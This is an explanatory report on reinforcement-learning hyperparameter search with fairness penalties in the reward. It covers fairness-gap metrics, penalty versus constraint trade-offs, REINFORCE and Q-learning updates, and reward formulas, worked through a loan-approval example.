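# Reinforcement learning for hyperparameter search with fairness penalties in the reward

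## Background: classifiers, their settings and group fairness gaps

Fairness-aware hyperparameter search looks for training settings that make a predictive model accurate and lead it to treat groups of people alike. Reinforcement learning is one way to run this search. A program called the agent proposes settings, a model trains with them, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The reward rises with the model's predictive performance and falls as the difference in how the model treats the groups grows.

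Most of the models discussed here are binary classifiers, which sort cases into two classes. A lender's classifier, for example, takes in an application (income, debts, payment history) and returns "approve" or "reject". It usually scores how likely each applicant is to repay, then approves everyone whose score is above some threshold. Suppose the applicants fall into two groups, A and B, and, for simplicity, that the lender's records show who repays and who defaults, even among people the model would reject. Y is 1 for an applicant who repays and 0 for one who defaults, Ŷ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, and G is the applicant's group.

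Deleting group membership from the application form would not solve the lender's problem, because other features often predict the group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) make this argument against "fairness through unawareness" in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. The lender therefore needs to know who belongs to which group, at least in the data it uses for checking.

### Parameters and hyperparameters

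A simple loan model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Training finds the weights that make the fewest or smallest errors on past loans, and these weights are the model's parameters. Hyperparameters are the settings that training does not adjust. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) lists several examples, including the choice of input features, the architecture of a neural network and the regularisation strength, which is how heavily training penalises large weights. The lender's hyperparameters would also include the depth of a decision tree, or the rule for filling in a missing income. A configuration is one complete set of these choices, and training with it produces one classifier.

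These choices can matter as much as the type of model. Franceschi and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment that classified product reviews as positive or negative. The search covered which word sequences to count, whether to drop very common words, and regularisation strengths from 0.00001 to 100,000. With well-chosen settings, a plain logistic regression reached 91.56% accuracy, almost the same as the 91.58% reached by one convolutional neural network, a much more complex model.

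The lender can't pick settings by their error on the training loans, because that would favour whatever lets the model memorise those loans. The usual remedy is to hold back some data as a validation set. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) presents the result as one problem nested inside another. With λ for the hyperparameters and θ for the parameters:

θ*(λ) = the θ with the lowest error on the training set, given λ

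λ* = the λ for which θ*(λ) has the lowest error on the validation set

The lender has to do a full training run to score each value of λ, and there is usually no convenient formula for how the score depends on λ. Search methods therefore treat training and scoring as a black box that takes a configuration and returns a score. Random search draws configurations without using earlier scores and keeps the best one. A reinforcement learning agent uses earlier scores to decide what to try next.

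Those two lines do not include groups. In *Can Fairness be Automated?*, Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2024) describe the basic form of an automated system, which takes a dataset and one metric and returns the pipeline that does best on that metric. If the metric is average accuracy, a small group has little effect on the choice. Suppose a validation set has 900 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. A configuration that gets ten more A cases right and nine more B cases wrong than another will be chosen over it, although its accuracy is about one point higher in A and nine points lower in B. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) warn about selecting models by average accuracy or loss.

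After 200 tries, the configuration with the best validation score owes its place partly to luck, so that score is too optimistic. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed large public collections of tuning runs and found that about 10% ended with a configuration that did worse on new data than the default or the first one tried. To get an unbiased estimate, the lender needs a third portion of data that plays no part in the search. Machine learning papers generally call this the test set. This report calls it the audit set because the lender uses it to check the chosen classifier's fairness as well as its accuracy.

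### Four measures of a fairness gap

Suppose the lender's classifier produces the following results on 100 applicants from each group. Tables like this, which count applicants by decision and outcome, are called confusion matrices.

| Decision | Group A, repays | Group A, defaults | Group B, repays | Group B, defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 60 | 5 | 34 | 24 |
| Rejected | 20 | 15 | 6 | 36 |

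Demographic parity requires equal approval rates, regardless of who repays. The gap is the distance from that ideal:

| P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B) |

Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, looks only at people who repay. It requires that they have the same chance of approval in both groups, or in other words that the true positive rates match:

| P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B) |

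Equalized odds, from the same paper, adds a requirement for people who default. The false positive rate, meaning the share of defaulters whom the model approves, must match too. That gives one gap for each outcome y:

| P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B) |, for y = 1 and y = 0

The accuracy gap compares how often the model is right, whichever way it decides:

| P(Ŷ = Y | G = A) − P(Ŷ = Y | G = B) |

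The loan model gives these values:

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Gap | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 65% | 58% | 7 points | B |
| Equal opportunity | 60 of 80 = 75% | 34 of 40 = 85% | 10 points | A |
| Equalized odds, repayers | 75% | 85% | 10 points | A |
| Equalized odds, defaulters | 5 of 20 = 25% | 24 of 60 = 40% | 15 points | Disputable |
| Accuracy | 75% | 70% | 5 points | B |

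The approval rate is lower in group B, which suggests that the model disadvantages that group. But the model rejects a quarter of creditworthy applicants in group A and only 15% in group B, which suggests the opposite. Group A has the higher approval rate because twice as many people in that group repay. The row for defaulters is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on whether people benefit from a loan they can't repay, which the formula can't determine.

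A search needs a single number, so anyone using equalized odds must also choose how to combine its two gaps. The larger gap is 15 points and the average is 12.5. Tan and colleagues subtract the average from 1, so a higher score in their tables is fairer. They also subtract the demographic parity gap from 1, so the lender's 7-point gap would become a score of 0.93. Other researchers divide one approval rate by the other, following the "80% rule" in the legal literature. The lender's ratio is 58/65, or about 0.89, which is above the 0.8 threshold.

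Which measure goes into the search makes a real difference. A flawless classifier would approve 80% of group A and 40% of group B. Its demographic parity gap would be 40 points, and its other gaps would all be zero. Approving everyone has nearly the reverse effect: the gaps for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds all vanish, but the model is now right about 80% of group A and 40% of group B. (This is also why nobody searches for a small gap alone. A useless model can have one.)

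Hardt and colleagues compared a lender's profits under different fairness requirements, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and four racial groups. They assumed the lender breaks even on applicants with an 82% chance of not defaulting, and computed the most profitable approval rule under each requirement. One threshold for everybody kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. The spread is wide, although the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight because the calculation counted a default on any of a person's accounts, which is far more common than default on a new loan.

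### Why settings can change a gap

The loan model makes 55 mistakes in 200 decisions. Accuracy depends only on that total, so another configuration trained on the same data could be equally accurate but make most of its mistakes in one group. For example, dropping an input feature reduces accuracy most in the group where that feature was informative. Heavy regularisation makes everyone's scores more similar, and a model that gives everyone the same score has no approval gap.

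Tan and colleagues measured the effect with image classifiers. One task was to tell whether a person's face is visible in a photograph, with men and women as the groups. Apart from retuning the other settings, they changed only the optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters during training. With the SGD optimiser, the model reached 67.55% accuracy with an accuracy gap of 4.31 points. With AdamW, it reached 67.46% with a gap of 6.80 points. The gaps had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points across runs, so the difference looks real, though not enormous. On a different set of face photographs, SGD had the larger gap, at 1.86 points compared with 0.64 for AdamW.

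That reversal is fairly typical of the evidence. Weerts and colleagues cite work by Perrone and others in which stronger regularisation often led to fairer results, whereas Tan and colleagues found that tuning the most common form of regularisation changed most of their fairness measures by less than half a point. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) reports no evidence that any hyperparameter choice is consistently fair or unfair. In experiments on training with added noise to protect privacy, *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) found that settings with similar performance could differ considerably in unfairness. Without a reliable recipe, the lender has to try configurations on its own data and measure the results.

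This also has a legal side in lending. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a recent argument that firms making high-stakes decisions should actively look for models that perform equally well overall but have less disparate impact on protected groups. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which uses mortgage lending as its case, extends the search from versions of one model to different model families.

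### Constraints, penalties and the Pareto frontier

Once the lender measures both accuracy and a gap, it has to decide how to rank configurations that do well on one and badly on the other. It could impose a fairness constraint, a limit ε that the gap may not exceed:

maximise performance(λ) subject to gap(λ) ≤ ε

Or it could subtract a penalty, with a penalty weight c that sets how much each point of gap costs:

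maximise performance(λ) − c × gap(λ)

The constraint rules out any configuration that breaks the limit, however accurate it is, whereas under the penalty enough accuracy can make up for any gap. The next example scores four configurations by accuracy and equal opportunity gap, and configuration 2 is the loan model from above.

| Configuration | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 16 points |
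| 2 | 72.5% | 10 points |
| 3 | 72.0% | 12 points |
| 4 | 71.5% | 2 points |

Configuration 3 is not worth choosing, because configuration 2 is both more accurate and fairer. The other three form the Pareto frontier, which means that no alternative to any of them is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Switching from one of these three to another either lowers accuracy and narrows the gap, or raises accuracy and widens it.

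Suppose the lender can accept a gap of up to 10 points. With that limit as a constraint, the search returns configuration 2, the most accurate one within the limit. With a penalty, the search never returns configuration 2, whatever the value of c. Configuration 1 has the highest total if c is below 0.25, and configuration 4 does if c is above 0.25. At exactly 0.25 these two tie at 71, while configuration 2 gets 70. A tiny change in c around 0.25 therefore makes the chosen gap jump from 16 points to 2.

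Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make this point more generally about training neural networks. A weighted sum can reach only the parts of the trade-off curve that lie on its convex envelope, roughly the outline a string would make if pulled tight around the curve. Configuration 2 is not on that envelope. In one of their tests, a classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. Every fixed penalty weight they tried either missed the requirement or overshot it and lost accuracy.

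Even where the frontier has no dents, c is awkward to choose. It sets how much accuracy to trade for fairness, but the lender learns the resulting gap only after the search ends. If the gap is too large, the lender must raise c and search again. Ramirez and colleagues also worry about accountability, because lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning, whereas loosening a limit from 2 points to 5 is a visible decision.

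A fairness penalty in a weighted sum may be appropriate if fairness is one preference among several, with no fixed limit. A lender that doesn't know in advance how much accuracy it would give up for fairness can also have the search approximate the whole frontier of trade-offs and choose from that. Weerts and colleagues find this approach in several existing systems. Even with a constraint, a classifier that stays within the limit on the lender's validation data may exceed it with next year's applicants.

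## How a reinforcement learning agent searches over settings

Suppose the lender has settled on a penalty weight and wants an agent to run the search. One episode goes like this:

1. The agent samples a configuration from its policy, for example a tree depth of 6 with strong regularisation.
2. A training program fits a classifier to the training set with those settings.
3. The program runs the classifier on the validation set and works out its accuracy and its fairness gap.
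4. The program combines the two numbers into a reward.
5. The agent updates its policy so that choices followed by a high reward become more likely.

The first configurations are close to random, because the policy usually starts by giving all settings roughly equal probabilities. Later ones cluster around settings that have earned high rewards. When the budget runs out, the lender can take the configuration with the highest reward and check it on the audit set.

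### Zoph and Le's controller

Zoph and Le (2016) used this loop in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* to design neural networks that classify small photographs. The reward depended only on validation accuracy, with no fairness term. In their survey *Neural Architecture Search*, White, Safari and colleagues (2022) credit the paper with starting the modern interest in automated network design.

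Their agent, called the controller, is a recurrent neural network, which produces a sequence one item at a time and takes each item as input for the next. The networks it designs are stacks of layers, and each layer slides a set of small filters across the image. In the simplest version, the controller picks a filter height for the first layer (1, 3, 5 or 7), then a filter width from the same list, then a number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64), and moves on to the next layer. For each choice, it scores every option, turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, and draws one option at random according to those probabilities.

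Choosing one setting at a time lets later choices depend on earlier ones, which is useful because settings interact. The regularisation strength that suits a tree of depth 3 may be wrong for a tree of depth 10. If a configuration λ consists of the choices a₁ to a_T, its probability is a product:

π(λ) = P(a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁) × … × P(a_T | a₁, …, a_T₋₁)

This also keeps the policy small. With 64 combinations per layer, a 15-layer network has 64¹⁵ possible designs, or about 10²⁷, so no computer could store a separate probability for each. The controller had two layers of 35 units.

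Zoph and Le trained each proposed network for 50 passes over 45,000 images and scored it on 5,000 others. The reward was the cube of the best accuracy from the last five passes. Cubing widens the gaps between high accuracies, so accuracies of 90% and 95% become rewards of 0.73 and 0.86.

After the agent had tried 12,800 networks, they took the one with the best validation accuracy and tuned its learning rate and a few other settings by grid search, which tries every combination from a short list. So even here the agent chose only the architecture, and a much simpler search chose the other settings. They measured error on the test set only after this tuning. Their best version, with extra filters added by hand, got 3.65% of the test images wrong, while the best human-designed network in their comparison got 3.46% wrong.

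### The REINFORCE update

The agent tries to maximise its average reward. Let φ stand for the numbers that determine the policy, such as the weights inside the controller. Let π(λ) be the probability that the policy gives to configuration λ, and R(λ) the reward that λ earns. The average reward is a sum over all configurations:

J(φ) = Σ π(λ) R(λ)

The agent needs the gradient of J, which is the direction in which to change φ so that J rises fastest. Changing φ changes how often the agent picks λ, but not how well the resulting classifier scores, so only π needs differentiating:

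∇J = Σ R(λ) ∇π(λ)

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because it includes the rewards of configurations that the agent has never tried. An identity from calculus, ∇π = π ∇log π, gets around the problem. It turns the sum into an average over configurations that the policy itself samples:

∇J = Σ π(λ) R(λ) ∇log π(λ) = E[R(λ) ∇log π(λ)]

A single sampled configuration therefore gives an estimate of the gradient. The estimate is right on average but very noisy. This is the REINFORCE rule, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. To reduce the noise, Zoph and Le subtract a baseline b from the reward. With a step size η, the update becomes:

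φ ← φ + η (R(λ) − b) ∇log π(λ)

The baseline does not bias the estimate, provided that b doesn't depend on the configuration that the agent has just sampled. Its average contribution is

E[b ∇log π(λ)] = b Σ ∇π(λ) = b ∇(1) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1, and a constant has a gradient of zero. Zoph and Le set b to a moving average of earlier accuracies, so the sign of R − b shows whether a configuration did better or worse than recent ones. Sheng, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *The Larger The Fairer?*, use nearly the same update in a search that does have a fairness penalty. Their system, FaHaNa, designs networks that diagnose skin diseases from photographs.

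In a worked example of one update, the lender's agent chooses only between weak and strong regularisation. Both options have a score of 0, so softmax gives each a probability of 0.5. The agent draws "strong". The resulting classifier has an accuracy of 0.75 and a penalty of 0.03 for its fairness gap, so the reward is 0.72. The baseline is 0.68, and the step size is 1.

With softmax, the gradient of log π is 1 minus the option's probability for the score of the chosen option, and minus the option's probability for the score of any other. That makes 0.5 for "strong" and −0.5 for "weak". Multiplying by R − b = 0.04 moves the scores to 0.02 and −0.02. The new probability of "strong" is

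e^0.02 / (e^0.02 + e^−0.02) ≈ 0.51

The baseline then moves too. If the newest reward has a weight of 0.1 in the moving average, b rises from 0.68 to 0.684.

The table shows what the baseline does, starting each time from a probability of 50%:

| Reward | Baseline | New probability of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | none | 67% |
| 0.64 | none | 65% |
| 0.72 | 0.68 | 51% |
| 0.64 | 0.68 | 49% |

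Without a baseline, the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever settings it has just tried, even if the result was poor. Better settings still become more likely over many episodes, because each trial raises their probability slightly more, but a few lucky draws early on can make the policy strongly favor worse settings.

Even with a baseline, learning is slow. If "strong" always earned 0.72 and "weak" always earned 0.64, the agent would typically need about 80 updates at this step size before it chose "strong" 90% of the time. The lender could instead have trained both classifiers once and compared them. A learned policy makes sense only when there are far too many configurations to try and what the agent learns about one setting carries over to combinations it has not yet sampled.

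The agent also has difficulty telling which settings in a configuration were good. The logarithm turns the product of probabilities into a sum, so every choice within a configuration gets the same factor R − b. If the agent picks a good tree depth and a poor regularisation strength, the update makes both more likely or both less likely. The agent can separate their effects only by repeatedly sampling them in different combinations.

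### Q-learning and changes during training

An agent can also adjust a setting while a model is training. Hansen (2016), in *Using Deep Q-Learning to Control Optimization Hyperparameters*, built an agent that controls the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters. In the more flexible of two versions, the agent can halve the rate, double it, or keep it and accept the current step.

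The agent bases each decision on a state, a short description of the current situation. Hansen's state has six numbers:

- the learning rate
- the model's current error
- a measure of how steeply the error falls in the direction of the step
- whether the error is better or worse than the lowest few so far
- how many times the program has evaluated the error
- how closely the last two step directions agree

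Q-learning estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. This value is the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a now and chooses well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose the action brings a reward r and leads to a new state s′. The agent then updates its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state, and γ is a discount factor, here between 0 and 1. After the last action of an episode there is no new state, so the term with γ is zero.

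Suppose the lender's agent raises the regularisation strength partway through training, and the validation score falls by 0.01, so r = −0.01. The best action in the new state has an estimated value of 0.05, and γ is 0.9. The target is −0.01 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.035. If the old estimate was 0.015 and η is 0.5, the new estimate is 0.025. The estimate rises despite the immediate fall in the validation score because the action led to a state with a high estimated value.

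With probability ε, such an agent acts at random so that it keeps testing alternatives. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest Q-value. Hansen started with ε at 1 and lowered it to 0.1 over the first 100 episodes. A table can hold the Q-values if there are only a few states. Hansen's states vary continuously, so a small neural network, called a deep Q-network, estimates the values.

Training this agent took 400,000 episodes, each with up to 1,000 steps, on a small classifier of speech sounds. But the policy could be reused on a classifier twice the size with three times as much data, and on both classifiers it reached lower errors than standard rules for setting the learning rate.

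*Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Deng, 2019) applies the idea to fairness. Its agent adjusts a margin for each racial group. The margin controls how clearly the model must separate one person's face from another's during training. The state contains the group, its current margin and a measure of how much the separation of its faces differs from that of Caucasian faces. The agent can keep, raise or lower the margin, and the reward is the resulting reduction in this difference.

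Q-learning can also choose settings between training runs. In *Hyp-RL* (2019), the agent picks the next configuration based on the configurations it has already tried and their rewards. *HyperQ-Opt* (2024) describes a state that also includes facts about the dataset, which could let an agent apply what it learned on one dataset to another.

### Bandit problems and sequential problems

Zoph and Le's controller makes dozens of choices in a row without training a classifier or receiving a score between them. The only "state" is the list of choices it has already made for the current configuration. For this reason, Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in *Neural Architecture Search*, prefer to treat the whole configuration as a single action.

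With one decision and one reward, the search is a multi-armed bandit problem. Each configuration has its own average reward, and trying one does not change the rewards of the others. The agent can therefore choose the settings within a configuration in any order, so the lender's agent could choose regularisation before tree depth. Sheng and colleagues' update includes a discount factor that gives less weight to the earlier choices in a configuration. It's hard to see what this adds when all the choices lead to the same reward at the same moment.

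A search is truly sequential if each action changes the situation in which the agent next acts. Hansen's problem is sequential because a learning rate that is too high at step 10 leaves the model in a worse state at step 11. Wang and Deng's is too, because the network keeps what it learned under the previous margin. Elsken and colleagues describe another example, by Cai and others, in which the state is a partly trained network. Each action changes the architecture without changing what the network computes, and training then continues.

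*Hyp-RL* is an in-between case. Training one configuration doesn't affect how another would score, so in that sense the search is still a bandit problem, but it does change what the agent knows. A configuration that will probably do badly could be worth trying if the result helps the agent make its next ten choices. To learn when this is worthwhile, an agent needs experience of many complete searches, which a lender with one dataset doesn't have.

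The lender's loop at the start of this section is a bandit problem. Its choices have no delayed consequences for Q-learning to account for, so the case for using reinforcement learning depends on how well the policy generalises from the configurations it has tried.

### Why the fairness gap needs no gradient

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters by following the slope of its error, but a fairness gap has no useful slope. The loan model approves 85% of the 40 people in group B who repay. A tiny change to the model's weights shifts everyone's score slightly, but usually moves nobody across the approval threshold, so the gap stays the same. If one more person is approved, the rate jumps to 87.5%. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Accuracy has the same problem, so training normally uses a smooth substitute for it. Many settings, such as tree depth,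 also take only whole-number values, so there is no slope to follow when adjusting them.

REINFORCE avoids all this because it differentiates only log π, the log of the agent's own probabilities, which are smooth. The reward enters the update as a plain number, as it does in Q-learning. The lender can therefore use the larger of the two equalized odds gaps, the ratio behind the 80% rule, or even a pass/fail test, without finding a smooth version first.

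This is convenient, but it isn't special to reinforcement learning. White and colleagues list easier handling of non-differentiable objectives as an advantage of black-box methods in general, and random search has it too. (Whether an agent finds better configurations than random search is a separate matter, for a later section.)

### Why each reward is expensive

Computing each reward requires a full training run. At two seconds per run, 12,800 runs would take about seven hours, which is manageable for a lender with a simple model, but at two hours per run they would take almost three years on one machine.

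Zoph and Le dealt with this by training 800 networks at once on 800 GPUs, the processors commonly used for neural networks. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) reports that the search took 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days, whereas White and colleagues say two weeks. The follow-up search by Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues took four days on 500 faster GPUs. It looked for a small building block on a modest dataset, then stacked copies of it to make networks for larger images. It also replaced REINFORCE with proximal policy optimization, which limits how far a single update can move the policy.

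There are other ways to reduce training time. Sheng and colleagues want networks that run quickly on small devices, so their program estimates each design's speed before training it. If the design is too slow, the program skips the training and gives the agent a reward of −1. Wang and Deng train for only one pass over the data after each change of margin and store the results for the agent to learn from. Some architecture searches share weights between similar networks, which avoids training each one from scratch but means that each network's score is an estimate.

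The fairness penalty itself adds very little to the computing bill. The gap comes from the same validation predictions as the accuracy.

### Classifiers that learn by reinforcement learning

In some papers on fairness and reinforcement learning, the agent is the classifier itself and does not search over settings. Its state is one person's data, its action is the predicted label, and its reward depends on whether the label is correct and on the person's group.

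In *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning with deep reinforcement learning*, Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023) trained a Q-network to screen emergency patients for COVID-19, giving it larger rewards for correct answers about patients from less common ethnic groups. They chose the network's hyperparameters by grid search.

*Balancing the Scales* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2024) trained classifiers as bandit agents to predict people's professions from short biographies, and scaled the rewards to offset gender imbalances within each profession. An ordinary supervised classifier with the same scaling was more accurate than the fairest agent (80.1% against 79.2%) and had a smaller gender gap in true positive rates (7.1 points against 8.5).

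## How the fairness penalty enters the reward

After each training run, the lender's program combines the classifier's accuracy and fairness gap into a single number, the reward, from which the agent learns. The formula it uses determines which classifier gets the highest reward. The examples below use five classifiers, with gaps in true positive rates given as fractions, so 0.12 is a gap of 12 percentage points.

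| Classifier | Accuracy | Gap | Accuracy − gap | Accuracy ÷ gap | Accuracy, or −1 if the gap exceeds 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 7.1 | −1 |
| B | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 16.6 | −1 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 78 | 0.78 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.035 | 0.765 | 22.9 | 0.80 |
| Constant | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | unbounded | 0.70 |

The constant classifier approves everyone, so it has no gap, and it is right 70% of the time because 70% of these applicants repay. All five classifiers are on the Pareto frontier, since any that is more accurate than another also has a larger gap. The three formulas on the right each rank a different classifier first: B, the constant one and D.

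### Performance minus a weighted gap

The simplest reward is the weighted penalty introduced earlier:

R = accuracy − c × gap

Wei and Niethammer (2020), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, point out that almost all methods that build fairness into training minimise a weighted sum of this kind. The weight sets how much lost accuracy a given reduction in the gap is worth.

Going from A to B lowers accuracy by 2 points and the gap by 7, so B has a higher reward than A once c exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29. Going from B to C lowers accuracy by 5 points and the gap by 4, so C has a higher reward than B once c exceeds 1.25. Going from C to the constant classifier, the lender loses 8 points of accuracy to close the last point of the gap.

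| Penalty weight | Highest reward |
|---|---|
| below 0.29 | A |
| 0.29 to 1.25 | B |
| 1.25 to 8 | C |
| above 8 | Constant |

D isn't in this table because no weight gives it the highest reward, as with configuration 2 in the earlier example. D has a higher reward than C only if c is below 0.8, and a higher reward than B only if c is above 2. On a plot of accuracy against gap, the straight line from C to B is at an accuracy of 0.811 at D's gap, and D is about a percentage point below it. A limit of 0.04 on the gap selects D, because A and B exceed the limit and C is less accurate.

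Ramirez and colleagues give an extreme example of this problem. A model has one adjustable number x between 0 and π/2, its error is cos x, and the quantity to limit is sin x, so the weighted total is cos x + c sin x. If c is below 1, the total is lowest at x = π/2, where the limited quantity is at its maximum. If c is above 1, the total is lowest at x = 0, where the limited quantity is zero but the error is at its maximum. No weight gives a compromise between these two extremes. If the error and the limited quantity are both convex functions of the model's parameters, a suitable weight exists for every limit the model can meet, but someone still has to find it.

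Changing the penalty's weight can move a search in the intended direction. *Data-Algorithm-Architecture Co-Optimization for Fair Neural Networks on Skin Lesion Dataset* (Sheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a reinforcement learning controller to design networks that diagnose skin diseases. The controller's reward is α × accuracy − β × unfairness, where unfairness is the sum of the absolute differences between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. With two groups, that sum equals the accuracy gap between them.

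| α | β | Accuracy | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 84.24% | 15.14 points |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 79.51% | 7.79 points |

Only the ratio β/α affects the ranking, so these settings correspond to penalty weights of 0.25 and 4. The networks would tie at a weight of about 0.64. The experiment has only one network for each setting, so it can't show whether the change between these weights is gradual or sudden.

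### Performance divided by the gap

A second form avoids the weight altogether:

R = accuracy / gap

*Muffin* (Sheng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) sums this ratio over several attributes, such as age. The ratio rewards proportional changes, so halving the gap doubles the reward whether the gap falls from 12 points to 6 or from 0.2 points to 0.1.

The ratio still has an implicit penalty weight, which varies from one classifier to another. For a classifier with reward R, a small reduction in the gap offsets a loss of accuracy R times as large. The rate is about 7 points of accuracy per point of gap at A, and 78 at C. The pressure to narrow the gap therefore grows as the gap gets smaller, which is the opposite of what most lenders would want.

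As the gap approaches zero, the reward grows without limit, so the constant classifier gets the highest reward. The lender could add a small number δ to the gap before dividing, but δ would have to exceed 0.0875 to rank C above the constant classifier again, and 0.0875 is larger than the gaps of B, C and D.

Large rewards also disrupt learning. Suppose an agent has two options with equal probabilities, a baseline of 17 and a step size of 1. It draws C, which has a reward of 78. The REINFORCE update multiplies the difference between the reward and the baseline, 61, by 0.5 and moves the two scores to about 30 and −30. The agent will now choose C practically every time. A much smaller step size would prevent this, but then the agent would learn almost nothing from the difference between A and B.

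Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, discuss a reward similar to the ratio but with a softer penalty. It was used to search for fast networks and has no fairness term. The reward is accuracy × (T/T₀)^β, where T is the time that a network takes, T₀ is the target time and β is a negative exponent. If the gap replaces time, β = −1 gives the ratio again, apart from a constant factor. An exponent closer to zero weakens the penalty. Among A to D, A has the highest reward if β is between 0 and −0.027, B if it is in the narrow range between −0.027 and −0.039, and C if it is below −0.039. Again, no value of β selects D, and a gap of zero still gives an infinite reward.

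### The constant classifier

With a weighted penalty, the constant classifier has the highest reward only when c is above 8, but an agent can settle on it at lower weights. At c = 5, C has a reward of 0.73 and the constant classifier has 0.70. If hundreds of heavily regularised configurations produce a constant classifier and only a few produce C, the agent will find the 0.70 reward early and keep choosing configurations that give it. It may then never sample C often enough to learn that C is better.

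*InstaNAS* (Cheng, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar collapse in a search that rewarded accuracy and speed. Its controller chooses a network for each image. Very fast networks were much easier to find than accurate ones, so early in training the controller learned to pick the simplest parts for every image and ignore accuracy. It could end up with a single, extremely fast network whose accuracy was close to random guessing.

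They changed the reward in two ways. Speed counts only if the accuracy part of the reward is positive, and then only as a factor between 0 and 1. The speed target also starts easy and becomes stricter during the search. The lender could tighten the limit on the gap in the same way, lowering it in stages from 0.12 to 0.04.

A minimum accuracy is simpler. In the 2024 skin disease search by Sheng and colleagues, any network below the required accuracy gets a reward of −1, whatever its fairness gap. The lender could set the minimum at 0.75, which excludes the constant classifier and keeps the other four. The report on FaHaNa, the same group's earlier search, shows why a minimum is sensible. It lists SqueezeNet with 15.65% accuracy and an unfairness score of 0.2159, and MobileNetV2 with 81.05% accuracy and a slightly worse score of 0.2325. A reward based only on fairness would favor SqueezeNet.

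### Scaling the terms and choosing a weight

The effect of a penalty weight depends on the units of accuracy and the fairness gap. If the lender's program records accuracy as a percentage, such as 85, and the gap as a fraction, such as 0.12, a weight of 1 has the same effect as a weight of 0.01 would if both were fractions, and fairness has almost no influence on the search. The scale of the penalty also depends on the fairness measure. A score that adds up each group's distance from the average tends to grow with the number of groups, so a weight that suits two groups may be too large for six.

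In *A Multi-Component Reward Function with Policy Gradient for Automated Feature Selection*, Khadka and Paudel (2025) use an agent to select input features for a loan model. Its reward includes the model's AUC, a performance score that can't exceed 1, and a much larger direct penalty, for example 8, for each sensitive feature it selects, such as age or gender. No gain in AUC can offset that penalty, so it works as a ban even though the formula is written as a trade-off. In their conclusion, they suggest that future work should build fairness constraints directly into the optimisation.

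The amount of variation in each term matters as well. If every configuration has a gap between 0.04 and 0.05, a weight of 1 can change the order of two configurations only if their accuracies are within a point of each other. Wei and Niethammer therefore rescale both terms before weighting them. For each one, they subtract the smallest value observed and divide by the range:

rescaled gap = (gap − smallest gap) / (largest gap − smallest gap)

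Among A to D, accuracy has a range of 0.07 and the gap has a range of 0.11. Giving the rescaled terms equal weight is the same as setting c = 0.07/0.11, or about 0.64, which selects B. Including the constant classifier changes the ranges to 0.15 and 0.12, which nearly doubles c to 1.25, where B and C tie. The lender should therefore take the ranges from a small trial run, leave out useless classifiers like this one, and keep the ranges fixed during the search.

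Equal weights are a popular default. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes one system that gives each of its three objectives a weight of one third and reports good trade-offs across all the user preferences tested. But Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) object in *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization* that equal weights treat one unit of fairness as equal to one unit of accuracy and direct the search to a single region of the trade-off.

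Their own search method, Fairband, spends a little training on many configurations and drops the weaker ones. It ranks them by α × accuracy + (1 − α) × fairness, with both measures between 0 and 1, and can adjust α as it goes:

α = 0.5 × (average fairness − average accuracy) + 0.5

If the configurations so far are more accurate than fair, α falls and fairness counts for more. Suppose the lender defines fairness as 1 minus the gap. A to D then have an average fairness of 0.946 and an average accuracy of 0.815, so α is 0.566, which corresponds to a penalty weight of 0.77. Accuracy gets more weight here mainly because 1 minus a gap is nearly always close to 1. If the lender measured fairness as a ratio of approval rates, the same classifiers could lead to a different weight. The lender no longer has to choose a weight directly, but the choice of fairness scale still affects it, less visibly.

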